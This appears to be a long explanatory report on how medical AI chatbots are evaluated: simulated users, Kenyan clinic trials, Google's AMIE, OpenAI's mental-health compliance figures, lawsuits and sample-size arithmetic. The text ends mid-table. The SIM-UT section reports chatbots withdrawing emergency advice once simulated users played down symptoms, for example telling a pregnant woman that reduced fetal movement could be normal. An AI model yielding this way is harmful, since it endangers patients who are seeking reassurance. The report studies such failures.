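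Simulated users probably lack variety because models keep playing the typical patient. *The Average Patient* (2026) told 17 models to answer symptom questionnaires as patients with a stated severity of illness. The models' answers varied 1.5 to 11 times less than those of real people with the same total score. On a standard depression questionnaire, people with high scores still answered "not at all" to 10–15% of the questions, since some sleep badly while others feel worthless. The models did so for 0–4.5%. Even students told to fake an injury for money gave answers closer to those of real patients than the models did. Filling in a questionnaire isn't the same as asking for advice, but a model that keeps playing the typical patient would also tend to succeed every time or never.

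Simulated conversations can each look real and still, as a set, include too few curt, confused or frightened patients. Matos, Buege and colleagues (2026), in *The complexities of patient-centred conversational artificial intelligence*, analysed 2,053 real conversations between patients and chatbots and built a simulator with separate settings for medical facts, emotional state, conversational strategy and style. Human graders could tell the simulated conversations from real ones only 55% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. But when the researchers tested four models with five patient personas, communication style could significantly change how urgent the models judged a case to be, so the mix of patients matters too.

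### VERA-MH and conversations about suicide

VERA-MH, a test developed at the mental health company Spring Health, uses simulated users to check how chatbots respond to people at risk of suicide. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026) examined how reliable an early version was. Clinicians had written ten user profiles that differed in age, symptoms, level of suicide risk and willingness to talk about it. Three AI models each played every profile in conversation with each of three chatbots (GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Gemini 3), for a total of 90 conversations.

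The grader uses the rubric to judge whether the chatbot notices signs of risk, asks about them directly, guides the user to human help, is supportive and keeps to the limits of what an AI should do. The grader rates each category as best practice, suboptimal or high potential for harm, or marks it as not relevant. The worst behaviour in a category determines its rating, so a kind tone can't make up for, say, describing a method of suicide.

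Three clinicians graded every conversation. Their agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.77, and an AI grader's agreement with their majority verdict was 0.81. Both figures are high for judgements of this kind. However, the researchers and all six clinicians in the study worked for Spring Health. The clinicians had also trained together on the rubric, and their shared employer and training may have raised their agreement. When clinicians disagreed, the most common split was between "best practice" and "high potential for harm". The four AI models that Bentley and colleagues tried as graders missed 15% to 23% of the ratings that the clinicians' majority had marked as potentially very harmful.

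The clinicians were less impressed by the simulated users. On a five-point scale, their median rating was 4 for how realistically the users presented their problems and 3 for how realistically they communicated, and some clinicians found them repetitive. The suicide risk that clinicians perceived matched the instructions in 71.6% of ratings, and in most mismatches the conversation seemed less risky than intended. Perceived openness about suicidal thoughts matched in only 36.5% of ratings, close to the one third expected if the three levels were assigned at random. This is a serious weakness, because a person who only hints at suicidal thoughts is the hardest for a chatbot to recognise.

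The 0.81 agreement between graders measures how consistently the AI model graded the transcripts, and it could have been just as high if the simulated users had been nothing like real people. Bentley and colleagues acknowledge that they don't yet know whether the results carry over to real conversations or to what happens to users. They have since changed the simulation so that the simulated users remember what they have already said.

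### SIM-UT and users who play down their symptoms

Another way to make simulated users realistic is to base them on the people who use a particular chatbot. *SIM-UT* (Mittal, Mundhra et al., 2026) did this for three health chatbots on WhatsApp: a diabetes coach in Kenya, a hearing service in South Africa and a screening tool for a breathing programme in India. Local staff compared the personas with samples of earlier conversations and revised them until they seemed representative. One persona is a Kenyan woman who mixes Swahili and English and is tired of being told to eat brown rice, which she can't afford.

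Across more than 5,000 turns of conversation, the chatbots often recognised an emergency at first, then withdrew their advice when the user played the symptoms down. In one conversation, a woman 32 weeks pregnant reported that her baby was moving less. When she added that she had felt a couple of small movements earlier and that babies sleep a lot, the chatbot told her this could be normal. The chatbot would have received full marks if graders had applied a rubric only to its first reply.

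The Kenyan chatbot at first maintained its emergency advice in two of nine such scenarios, and after several rounds of changes it did so in all nine. Some faults were outside the language model. In one case, the software ended a conversation about dangerously high blood pressure after childbirth because the user had replied politely. The Indian chatbot accepted four unsuitable people in the first round and none in the second.

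The improvements are probably real, but they are hard to measure. Mittal and colleagues added scenarios between rounds. In the Kenyan tests, a fault let one simulated user's details leak into the next conversation until the final round. The team also retested the chatbots on failures it had used to fix them. Even nine successes in a row on fresh scenarios would be compatible with a failure rate as high as 28%. In South Africa, the revised chatbot stopped reassuring a parent whose child had signs of meningitis, but it still only recommended going to a clinic or pharmacy "soon".

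Mittal and colleagues say that live monitoring is still needed after release, because real users vary more in language and literacy than any set of personas and have longer conversations. They also doubt that user satisfaction would reveal this kind of failure. Someone who hopes to avoid a trip to hospital may be pleased with a chatbot that agrees they don't need to go.

### Finding failures and forecasting harm

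The SIM-UT results are good evidence that simulated users can find faults before release. To do this, they only have to say things a real person might say. A clinician can see that the reply in the conversation about the baby's movements is dangerous, whether one in ten pregnant women would play down the symptom or one in a thousand. Developers can also use simulated users to search for faults systematically. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health* (2026) combines five psychological vulnerabilities with six intentions to make 30 user profiles, and uses them to test nine chatbots.

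A clean result with simulated users is weaker evidence than a clean result with human testers. Seshadri and colleagues found that simulated users exposed different failures than people did, so a chatbot could pass every simulated conversation and still fail in ways nobody had tested.

Forecasting how often a chatbot will fail people requires much more:

failure rate among real users = sum, over each kind of user, of (share of real users of that kind × failure rate with that kind)

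Suppose a chatbot wrongly reassures 2% of people who describe their chest pain fully and 30% of those who play it down (these numbers are invented). If half of a developer's simulated users play down their pain, the chatbot will wrongly reassure 16% of all simulated users. The true rate is 4.8% if only 10% of real users play down their pain, and 21.6% if 70% do. Developers need records of real conversations to find out what share of users do this. Simulation can estimate the failure rate for each kind of user, but only if the simulated users behave like real users of that kind.

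VERA-MH has the same problem. Clinicians rated 23.9% of the chatbots' behaviour as having high potential for harm, but they judged the simulated user to be at some risk of suicide 86% of the time, so the 23.9% is a poor guide to conversations in general. Even an accurate failure rate would not show whether people act on the advice or are injured.

The current evidence therefore supports using simulated users to find failures, but not to predict how often real people will be harmed. None of these studies has compared the failure rate in simulations with the injury rate among real users.

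### Calibrating simulated users to human data

Researchers have begun to adjust simulated users to behave more like people. *KnowledgeGain* (2026) did this for readers of science news by comparing how simulated and human readers answered questions.

| | Correct | Wrong | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 35.2% | 40.7% | 24.1% |
| Model answering directly | 91.6% | 8.4% | 0% |
| With reader personas | 90.2% | 9.8% | 0% |
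| With limited memory as well | 77.6% | 22.4% | 0% |
| Fully adjusted simulator | 39.1% | 30.5% | 30.4% |

Instructing the model to act as a particular kind of reader made almost no difference, which casts doubt on simulations that rely on such instructions, like the Oxford one. Limiting what the model could remember, letting it answer "I don't know" and having it sample from several possible answers brought the share of correct answers close to the human figure. But the adjusted simulator still gave too few wrong answers, so simulated tests of health advice could miss people who leave a conversation confident but mistaken.

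Other attempts have had mixed results. When Zhou and colleagues rewrote a simulated customer's instructions to reflect how people had behaved, some features became more human, but the overall resemblance to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6 and the success rates moved further from the human ones. *The Average Patient* had more success by giving a model an actual patient's symptoms to put into words, which restored half to two-thirds of the missing variation in interviews.

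Simulated users that match average human behaviour are useful for choosing between chatbots only if they also favour the ones that people do best with. *KnowSim* (2026) tests whether simulated users that learn during the conversation rank different versions of an assistant in the same order as human participants do.

In medicine, the main obstacle is access to data. *Human-Likeness is Multi-Dimensional* (2026) compares AI patients with actors trained to play patients, because privacy rules make real consultations hard to obtain. Researchers could avoid this problem by using the published Oxford conversations. They could adjust a simulator on five of the vignettes and test whether it predicts people's decisions on the other five. Companies that run chatbots can also use their own records. *Beyond Simulations* (2026), for example, checks test results for the mental health chatbot Ash against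 20,000 real conversations.

Until a simulator has passed such a test, Zhou and colleagues recommend using simulated users to compare systems broadly, then having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to check whether the ranking holds. The human part need not be expensive. Detecting a rise from 44% to 54% in correct decisions would take about 390 people per chatbot, or 780 to compare two. At the Oxford trial's rate of £2.25 each, they would cost about £1,750, plus the doctors' time to write the cases.

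## What has been found when graded advice reached real people?

In two studies of the same AI tool, researchers in Kenya phoned patients a week after their clinic visits to track outcomes, which tests with vignettes and simulated users can't measure. In both studies, expert graders saw clear improvements in clinicians' work, but the researchers found no significant change in patients' outcomes.

### Fewer errors at Penda Health

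Penda Health runs clinics in Nairobi where most patients see a clinical officer, who has three years of training and a year of supervised practice. Its tool, AI Consult, works in the background while the officer types notes. OpenAI's GPT-4o checks the notes at each stage of the visit and returns a green, yellow or red signal. Officers must open a red alert before they can continue, but they may ignore it.

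Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, studied 39,849 visits to 15 Penda clinics in early 2025. Penda had given an AI decision-support tool to about half of its clinical officers, chosen at random, and the study compared their visits with those of the other officers. OpenAI paid for the study and took part in the analysis.

A panel of 108 physicians graded the notes from 5,666 visits without knowing which officers had the tool. They rated the history, tests, diagnosis and treatment from 1 to 5, and a rating of 1 or 2 counted as a clinically meaningful error. After a one-month introduction, officers with the tool made 32% fewer errors in taking histories, 10% fewer in choosing tests, 16% fewer in diagnosis and 13% fewer in treatment. Penda also phoned patients eight days after their visits. (The first two rows of the table are calculated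 from the reductions that Korom and colleagues report.)

| | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Visits with a treatment error, as graded | about 57% | about 49% |
| Visits with a diagnostic error, as graded | about 35% | about 29% |
| Patients who felt no better | 4.3% | 3.8% |
| Patients who went to another clinic or hospital unreferred | 2.9% | 3.0% |
| Unplanned return visits to Penda | 6.2% | 6.0% |

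Graders found a treatment error in about half of all visits, yet about 96% of the patients who answered the phone felt better. Many common illnesses clear up regardless of treatment, and some errors, such as missing high blood pressure, cause harm years later. So a graded error is a poor predictor of whether a particular patient will still be ill the following week.

It is less clear whether fewer errors helped patients. The share who felt no better fell by 12% and treatment errors fell by 13%, as we would expect if bad outcomes fell in proportion to graded errors. But if the tool had no effect on patients, a difference in outcomes at least this large would still arise by chance about 23% of the time. About 60% of patients didn't answer the follow-up call, and those who did may not be typical.

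Patients' behaviour was also an unreliable sign of harm. Patients sought care outside Penda less often when graders thought they had received inappropriate medicines (7.9%) than when graders thought all their medicines were appropriate (12.3%). Korom and colleagues suggest that patients judge a visit partly by whether they get the medicine they wanted. If a clinic stopped giving out needless antibiotics, more of its patients might therefore go elsewhere.

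The graded improvement is also uncertain. The physicians agreed poorly about which visits contained errors (kappa 0.22 to 0.29). Random grading mistakes usually make a real difference look smaller, so the tool may have prevented more errors than the grades suggest. But the graders saw only the notes, and officers with the tool wrote longer ones (about 600 characters compared with 490 by the end of the study), so some of the improvement may have been in note-taking rather than care. The largest improvement was in history-taking, where graders couldn't tell an officer who asked a question but didn't write down the answer from one who never asked.

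AI graders' assessments showed a larger benefit than the physicians' did. Treatment errors fell by 21.5% according to GPT-4.1's grades, compared with 12.7% according to the physicians'. Korom and colleagues acknowledge that the difference may be because the officers had revised their notes in response to one language model before another graded them.

Penda's staff also filed 12 safety reports, seven of them about patients whose officers had the tool. One patient in each group died. The patient in the group without the tool was a young adult with chest pain and a racing heart. AI Consult was running silently for comparison and had produced several red alerts that the officer couldn't see. In the other group, an infant with low oxygen levels died after the tool had recommended giving oxygen. A grader could have given that advice full marks, but the officer may never have seen the alerts, which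 the software did not display reliably at that stage.

### A second trial with better follow-up

In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues tested the tool again at 16 Penda clinics between April and July 2025. They randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without it and enrolled 9,691 patients. Research assistants, who didn't know which group each patient was in, called the patients on days 3 and 14 and lost touch with fewer than 1% of them.

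The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days. This included coming back with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned emergency or higher-level care, and safety events such as a missed diagnosis or death. Six Kenyan family physicians decided which events counted, again without knowing the patient's group.

Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients whose officers had the tool and 2.0% of those whose officers did not. After adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the margin of error extended from 45% lower to 8% higher. The adjustment probably reversed the direction of the difference because the groups were unevenly spread across clinics. At the busiest clinic, 1,088 patients saw an officer with the tool and 401 saw one without it.

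The same panel rated the notes from 2,000 visits. Officers with the tool had 74% higher odds of a better rating for their diagnosis and 71% higher odds for their treatment plan. As in the first study, the experts rated care with the tool more highly, but the researchers could not show better outcomes.

Better grades may still make a difference to patients, because the trial could easily have missed a worthwhile benefit. Agweyu and colleagues designed it to detect a halving of treatment failure, from 2% to 1%, and a tool that reduces treatment errors by about 13% is unlikely to halve the number of patients who stay ill. The trial is therefore good evidence only against a very large benefit.

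Officers also left much of the advice unused. The panel judged 92% of the 1,000 red alerts it reviewed mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Officers followed 19.5% of the alerts fully, 57.3% partly and 23.2% not at all, and the panel thought their decision was justified in only 28.4% of cases. In the first study, Penda had coached officers and shown them how often they left red alerts unresolved compared with their peers. Agweyu and colleagues added no such incentives because they wanted to test the tool in ordinary use.

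Even this outcome measured more than injury. Treatment failures included "inappropriate prescription" and "missed diagnosis", which are judgements much like those graders make about notes, so the same mistaken belief could affect both the outcome and the grades.

Hospital admission and death depend less on opinion, but they were rare, affecting 14 patients with the tool and 17 without. NIHR Birmingham BRC's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* (2026) describes the tool as safe. Agweyu and colleagues found no sign of harm from it, but they warn that the trial was too small to rule out rare injuries, and that detecting modest differences in such events could take more than 100,000 patients.

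Graders who see only the notes may reward good writing, but researchers can reduce this problem without waiting for rare injuries. In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026), health workers at two Nigerian clinics drafted a care plan and could revise it after seeing a model's feedback. Physicians at the clinics examined and treated the same patients, then assessed the original and final plans without knowing which was which. Laboratory tests for common conditions also provided a check that didn't depend on anyone's notes.

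### Google's chatbot in a Boston clinic

At Penda, the model's advice reached patients through a trained clinician. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026), patients talked directly to AMIE, a medical chatbot that Google built on its Gemini models. One hundred adults with urgent appointments at a Boston primary care clinic described their problems to AMIE up to five days beforehand. AMIE asked them questions and suggested possible diagnoses, and their doctors received the transcript. The analysis covers the 98 patients who kept their appointments.

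AMIE's list of possible diagnoses included the final diagnosis in 90% of cases, and its first suggestion was right in 56%. Physicians who didn't know the source rated AMIE's diagnoses and care plans as similar in overall quality to those of the clinic's staff. Safety ratings didn't differ significantly, but the physicians rated the staff's plans as more practical and more cost-effective.

A physician watched each of the 100 conversations live and could stop it if the patient seemed to be at risk. Physicians stopped none of them, but with a sample of this size the true rate could still be as high as 3%. They stepped in three times without ending the conversation, including once to rule out a possible emergency and once to explain when to seek emergency care. They also spoke to each patient afterwards and corrected any errors.

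This supervision was sensible, but because of it the study can't show what would have happened to the same patients alone at home. The clinic had also screened out emergencies, and the researchers excluded pregnant patients and mental health problems. The study had no comparison group without AMIE. The researchers never showed AMIE's care plans to patients or doctors, so the safety ratings describe plans that nobody followed.

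The 90% figure may also be somewhat too high. Doctors could read AMIE's suggestions before making their own diagnosis, and in 52 of the 98 cases no diagnostic test confirmed the final answer. If a doctor accepted AMIE's suggestion and the illness went away on its own, AMIE would have been marked correct even if the suggestion was wrong. Brodeur and colleagues found that accuracy remained high in the 46 cases with a confirming test, though it tended to be lower than in the other 52.

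### OpenAI's compliance figures for mental health

A company that runs a popular chatbot can grade responses on a much larger scale than clinic studies, which involve thousands of patients at most. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes this grading for conversations about psychosis and mania, suicide and self-harm, and emotional reliance on the chatbot. The company wrote detailed guides to desired and undesired behaviour with the help of mental health experts. It then estimated how often ChatGPT's responses in live use failed to comply fully with these guides, before and after an update to GPT-5 in October 2025.

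OpenAI also ran automated tests on difficult conversations and had psychiatrists and psychologists review more than 1,800 responses. The three methods gave quite different results.

| Fall in non-compliant or undesired responses | Live use (estimate) | Automated test | Clinicians' ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis and mania | 65% | 89% (from 73% to 8%) | 39% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 65% | 61% (from 23% to 9%) | 52% |
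| Emotional reliance | about 80% | 94% (from 50% to 3%) | 42% |

The first two columns compare the update with an earlier version of GPT-5, while the clinicians compared it with the older GPT-4o. This makes the gap more puzzling, because OpenAI had already reported that GPT-5 gave over 25% fewer poor responses than GPT-4o in mental health emergencies. If a 65% reduction followed a 25% one, the total reduction would be 74% (1 − 0.75 × 0.35), nearly twice the 39% that clinicians saw. The clinicians worked on deliberately difficult conversations, which may explain the difference. The automated measures may also reward changes that clinicians don't value.

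The clinicians agreed with one another on 71% to 77% of responses, which would be a kappa of 0.42 to 0.54 if they had marked half of the responses as undesirable. This much disagreement is normal for such ratings and gives little reason to doubt the improvement, which appeared in all three areas under all three methods.

The live figures depend on finding the right conversations, which is difficult because they are rare. OpenAI estimates that 0.01% of messages, or 100 per million, show possible signs of psychosis or mania. Suppose, with invented accuracy figures, that a detector catches 90 of those 100 and wrongly flags one in every thousand other messages. It would flag about 1,090 messages, and only 8% of them would show those possible signs. A compliance rate for the flagged messages would then mostly describe ordinary conversations. OpenAI acknowledges that its detection produces false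 positives and that its estimates may change materially.

OpenAI estimates that 0.15% of people who use ChatGPT in a given week have a conversation with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Its figures show that these people became more likely to receive a response that experts approve of. OpenAI did not report what happened to them, so we don't know whether more of them called a crisis line or told a friend, or whether fewer hurt themselves.

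OpenAI's other work on the subject also doesn't measure what happened to users afterwards. The company has since turned to risks that become clear only over time, from signals spread across many messages, and has tested "safety summaries" for recognising them. The published results from everyday chats are about the responses, which remained comparable, and users had no meaningful preference between them. Measuring compliance is still useful, because a model that gives suicidal users dangerous answers needs fixing even before there is data on injuries. But a 65% fall in non-compliant responses does not mean that harm fell by 65%.

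### Why unsafe answers can't be converted into injuries

Some researchers have tried to estimate the scale of the danger by multiplying an error rate by the number of users. In *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions*, Draelos, Afreen and colleagues (2025) collected 888 answers from four chatbots to 222 common health questions, mostly in late 2024. Physicians rated 5% of Claude's answers as unsafe, and about 13% of those from GPT-4o and Llama. Draelos and colleagues write that, with 43 million Americans asking chatbots medical questions every month, even the 5% rate would mean over 2 million unsafe answers. By early 2026, more than 40 million people a day were asking ChatGPT about health, and at that scale rates of 5% to 13% would give 2 to 5 million unsafe answers every day.

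Even as a count of answers, this figure is unreliable. The researchers chose questions because people might act on the answers, and did not weight them by how often people ask them. Only one physician rated each answer. The models are also several generations old, and the study's results differed by a factor of more than two between chatbots of the same period.

The larger problem is that Draelos and colleagues called an answer "unsafe" if any part of it could harm a patient who acted on it, and the harm often depended on facts about the patient that the question left out. One chatbot suggested potassium-rich food for high blood pressure, which is dangerous mainly for people with kidney disease or on certain medicines. Another advised keeping a child with mucus in the throat hydrated with water, soup or herbal tea, which can kill a young infant but is reasonable for a six-year-old. The physicians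 were right to object, because the chatbots should have asked for the missing facts, but these answers don't endanger most of the people who receive them.

So the calculation needs another step before uptake and injury, namely the share of readers to whom the danger applies. With invented figures for all three, 2 million unsafe answers could mean:

- low estimate: 2,000,000 × 5% at risk × 40% act on it × 2% injured = 800 injuries
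- high estimate: 2,000,000 × 50% at risk × 80% act on it × 10% injured = 80,000 injuries

None of these percentages is absurd, yet the two totals they produce differ by a factor of 100. Neither total accounts for injuries that would have happened anyway or that good advice prevented. Draelos and colleagues note that nobody knows how often physicians' own answers are unsafe, though they expect the rate to be far below 5%.

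### What case reports and lawsuits can establish

Some people who consult chatbots are injured. *A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (*Annals of Internal Medicine: Clinical Cases*, 2025) describes a 60-year-old man who came to an emergency department convinced that his neighbour was poisoning him. He had read about the dangers of table salt (sodium chloride) and decided to remove chloride from his diet. After consulting ChatGPT, he had spent three months replacing salt with sodium bromide that he bought online. His blood contained 1,700 mg of bromide per litre, more than 200 times the top of the normal range. He hallucinated, tried to escape from the hospital and stayed there for three weeks before recovering.

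His doctors could be confident that bromide had made him ill, because they measured it and he improved as it left his body. They had much less evidence about ChatGPT's part. They never saw the conversation and had only his report of reading that bromide can replace chloride. They thought the answer had probably been about other uses, such as cleaning. When they asked ChatGPT 3.5 what could replace chloride, the answer included bromide and a note that context mattered, but no specific health warning.

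The case shows how a defensible answer can lead to an injury. Bromide can replace chloride for some purposes, so a grader who thought the question was about chemistry might have passed the answer. A rubric writer would have had to imagine someone planning to eat bromide to catch the danger.

Lawsuits may eventually provide better evidence, because courts can order companies to hand over conversations and can hear experts on both sides. The current suits allege several kinds of harm:

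- Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* reports a claim that the chatbot designed a schedule for a woman to come off the anti-seizure medicine that was keeping her alive. This would be an error of commission.
- In Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*, a man alleges that inaccurate advice led him to put off seeking care until he had a massive blood clot in the lungs.
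- Several families have sued over suicides. Washenko (2026), in *Another parent has filed a wrongful death suit against OpenAI*, describes a claim that ChatGPT did not do enough to prevent a death, and CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide* covers a mother's claim that the chatbot's design led to her daughter's.
- In October 2026, Tech Justice Law, which represents plaintiffs, announced three more suits against OpenAI, one of them over the death of a 15-year-old.

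These are allegations from people seeking to hold the company responsible. Even if courts accept all of them, we can't calculate an injury rate from the number of lawsuits, because we don't have a complete count of injuries or know how many people received similar advice. Many injuries never reach a doctor or lawyer who thinks to ask about a chatbot. Draelos and colleagues point out that people are unlikely to search a patient's chat history after a catastrophe.

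Coincidence also makes individual cases hard to interpret when a product has so many users. Suppose a chatbot has 100 million users, and 10 in every 100,000 people like them die by suicide each year. Then 10,000 users would die by suicide each year even if the chatbot had no effect, and many of them would have talked to it beforehand. If it raised the risk by 5%, there would be 500 more deaths, but reading individual cases could not reliably separate them from the rest. If it lowered the risk by 5%, there would be 500 fewer deaths, but the people it saved would not appear in case reports.

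Michigan Public (2026) describes a Kenyan clinical officer who says AI Consult helped her catch a heart defect in an infant she would otherwise have sent home. Like the bromide case, this is a single example. It shows how the tool can help, but the trial of nearly 10,000 patients found no significant difference in treatment failure.

### How many people a direct test would need

To find out whether a safer model prevents injuries, researchers would have to give two versions to separate groups at random and count the injuries in each. The number of people needed in each group is approximately:

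n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the injury rates with the two versions. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false positive to 5% in a two-sided test, and the 0.84 gives the study an 80% chance (its power) of detecting a real difference of this size.

Suppose the old version injures 1 in 10,000 users and the new one halves that to 1 in 20,000. Then p₁ is 0.0001 and p₂ is 0.00005:

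- the first term is 2.80² = 7.84
- the bracket is about 0.0001 + 0.00005 = 0.00015
- the squared difference is 0.00005² = 0.0000000025
- n = 7.84 × 0.00015 ÷ 0.0000000025 = about 470,000 people per group

The number is so large because a comparison depends on how many injuries occur as well as how many people take part. With 470,000 people in each group, researchers would expect about 47 injuries with the old version and 23 or 24 with the new one. With 10,000 in each group, they would expect one injury or none, and could learn almost nothing from the difference.

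The next table applies the formula to other cases, including the outcomes from Kenya.

| Outcome | Change to detect | People per group |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment failure | 2% to 1% | 2,300 |
| Feeling no better after eight days | 4.3% to 3.8% | 24,400 |
| Treatment failure | 2% to 1.74% (13% lower) | 43,000 |
| Injury | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 20,000 | 470,000 |
| Injury | 1 in 10,000 to 0.87 in 10,000 (13% lower) | 8.7 million |

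These are minimum figures. Patients of the same clinician tend to have similar results, so Agweyu and colleagues increased their sample by half to allow for this, and added more for possible dropouts. The second and third rows help explain why neither Penda study could determine whether patients benefited. The first study would have needed about five times as many patients to answer the phone, and the second about nine times as many participants.

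A large AI company could easily find enough people. Two groups of 470,000 make 940,000, or less than 3% of the people who ask ChatGPT about health on a single day. The company could release an update to a random half of them first, so nobody would go without a service they would otherwise have had. But to find out who was injured, it would need permission to see medical records, or it would have to make a very large number of phone calls. Missing answers would matter far more than they did in Kenya. If 60% of users did not respond, and people in hospital were less likely to respond than others, the survey could miss most of the injuries.

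Studying people at higher risk would be more practical. If 1% of people who ask about sudden chest pain suffer serious harm that better advice could prevent, a trial would need about 4,700 people per group, roughly the size of the second Kenyan trial, to detect a halving of that rate. The result would apply only to chest pain. But if researchers also graded each reply, they could check whether people who received higher-scoring replies reached hospital sooner and suffered less harm.

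## Have expert checklists predicted outcomes in medicine before?

Researchers have compared expert scores of doctors and hospitals with later outcomes, and most of the scores predict those outcomes only weakly. The scores come from exams that examiners mark against checklists, and from hospitals' reports of how often they carry out recommended steps. The outcomes are complaints against doctors and patient deaths, taken from official records. In one large study of doctors, the part of the exam most like a rubric did not predict outcomes.

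### Exam scores, complaints and deaths

*Physician Scores on a National Clinical Skills Examination as Predictors of Complaints* (Tamblyn, Abrahamowicz and colleagues, 2007) followed 3,424 doctors who took Canada's clinical skills exam between 1993 and 1996 and went on to practise in Ontario or Quebec. In this exam, candidates question and examine people trained to play patients, while a physician marks each candidate against a checklist written for the case. The doctors had also taken a written exam. The researchers counted the complaints that regulators upheld against each doctor until 2005.

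The last column of the table shows how many times more complaints doctors received if they scored two standard deviations lower, roughly the distance from the 84th percentile to the 16th.

| Part of the exams | How examiners tested it | Reliability | Relative rate of complaints (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| History and examination | Checklist for each case | 0.66 | 0.98 (0.83–1.16) |
| Problem-solving | Short written answers after each case | 0.54 | 1.02 (0.88–1.19) |
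| Communication | Behaviour towards the patient in 3 or 4 cases | 0.41 | 1.38 (1.18–1.61) |
| Medical knowledge | About 450 multiple-choice questions | 0.91 | 1.25 (1.03–1.50) |
| Clinical decisions | "Key feature" problems | 0.64 | 1.51 (1.25–1.84) |

The checklist score was unrelated to complaints, even those about quality of care. The communication score did predict complaints, although it was less reliable than the checklist score. The best predictor was a score on written problems about "key features", the decisions in a case where doctors tend to make mistakes that could affect the patient. Tamblyn and colleagues suggest choosing checklist items in the same way. That seems sensible for rubrics too, but the written problems and the checklist also differed in format, so the choice of items may not explain the whole difference.

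Even the scores that predicted complaints could not identify which individual doctors would receive them. Doctors in the bottom quarter for communication scores had 4.26 upheld complaints per 100 years of practice, compared with 2.51 for the top quarter. But the 853 doctors in the bottom quarter had only 236 upheld complaints in total, so at least 72% of them had none. Complaints also do not necessarily involve an injury. About half of all complaints concerned attitude or communication, which may be why the communication score predicted them.

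*The relationship between licensing examination performance and the outcomes of care* (Norcini et al., 2014) linked about 61,000 hospital stays in Pennsylvania to the US licensing exam scores of the doctors in charge, all of whom had graduated from medical schools abroad. After adjustment for differences between patients, doctors and hospitals, each additional standard deviation in score was associated with about 4% lower mortality. At a hypothetical death rate of 5%, that would be 2 fewer deaths per 1,000 patients.

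A later study of nearly 200,000 Pennsylvania hospital stays also linked higher scores to lower mortality, according to the licensing exam's official website (USMLE, 2023). Neither study assigned patients to doctors at random, and several doctors usually treat each hospital patient, so some of the difference in mortality may come from working at a better hospital or with better colleagues. Norcini and colleagues used a multiple-choice exam, so their result supports testing doctors' knowledge more than it supports checklists.

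### Checklists against experts' overall ratings

Examiners can also rate a performance as a whole. Regehr and colleagues (1998) compared such ratings with checklists for 53 trainee surgeons, who each performed eight simulated procedures. For each procedure, one examining surgeon completed a checklist of steps and then gave overall ratings, while another gave only overall ratings.

The checklist scores accounted for 58% of the variation in the trainees' level of training. Adding the same surgeon's overall ratings raised this to 71%. Surgeons who rated without a checklist predicted level of training about as well as those who had just completed one. The pattern was similar for predicting independent judgements of the finished work. An earlier preliminary study, *Objective structured assessment of technical skill (OSATS) for surgical residents*, found that overall ratings separated junior from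 senior trainees but checklists did not. However, seniority isn't a patient outcome, and an examiner who recognises a senior trainee may rate them more generously.

Checklists can even rank experienced doctors below beginners. In *OSCE checklists do not capture increasing levels of clinical expertise* (Hodges et al., 1999), 14 medical students, 14 trainee family doctors and 14 practising family doctors each interviewed two simulated patients. The practising doctors got the best overall ratings and the worst checklist scores. A common explanation is that experienced doctors ask fewer questions because they know which ones matter, while a checklist gives credit for asking every question on it.

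This doesn't prove that the practising doctors' shortcuts were safe. The three groups' diagnoses were about equally accurate, so the outcome closest to the patient's interests gave no reason to prefer either the checklist or the overall rating. A 2015 review of 45 studies by Ilgen and colleagues also found that checklists distinguished between levels of training better than the early work had suggested.

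The Hodges study is still a reason to be careful with doctors' low scores on rubrics for AI advice, which may partly reflect the same penalty for brevity. Replacing rubrics with overall ratings would have its own drawback, since the clinicians who rated chatbot answers for Vishwanath and colleagues agreed poorly about individual answers.

### Hospitals that follow the recommended steps

Hospital quality measures resemble rubrics more closely than exams do. Experts choose steps that guidelines recommend, such as giving aspirin to a patient with a heart attack, and a hospital's score on each is the share of eligible patients who receive it. *Relationship between Medicare's hospital compare performance measures and mortality rates* (Werner and Bradlow, 2006) compared ten such measures with deaths at 3,657 US hospitals, after adjusting for how ill the patients were.

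For heart attacks, hospitals at the 75th percentile of performance had 30-day mortality 0.6 percentage points lower than hospitals at the 25th, and one-year mortality 1.2 points lower. The 30-day difference is 6 deaths per 1,000 patients, which matters to a health service but is little help to a patient choosing between two hospitals. For heart failure, the one-year difference was only 0.2 points and could easily have been due to chance. *Hospital quality for acute myocardial infarction* (2006) reports a similarly weak relationship across 962 hospitals, where the heart-attack measures together explained 6% of the variation in 30-day mortality.

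Part of that link may have causes other than the measured steps. Werner, Bradlow and Asch used clinical trials of the listed treatments to calculate how much mortality would differ between hospitals if those treatments were the only cause (*Does hospital performance on process measures directly measure high quality care*, 2007). For most heart-attack measures, the observed differences were three times as large (*Hospital Performance Measures and Quality of Care*, 2008). Hospitals that reliably give aspirin probably do many other things well. A rubric could likewise rank models correctly because capable models also avoid dangers that nobody listed. In that case, changing a model only to meet the listed criteria would bring a smaller benefit than the ranking implies.

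Fonarow and colleagues (2007) tested heart-failure measures on individual patients. They followed 5,791 people for 60 to 90 days after discharge from 91 US hospitals, and 8.6% died. The table combines the death rates in Patient Care Online's *Heart Failure Performance Measures Trivial For Survival* (2007) with the compliance figures in Phillips's commentary, *Payers for Performance, Beware!* A hazard ratio of 0.90 means patients who received the step died at a rate 10% lower than eligible patients who didn't.

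| Step | Eligible patients who received it | Hazard ratio for death (95% interval) |
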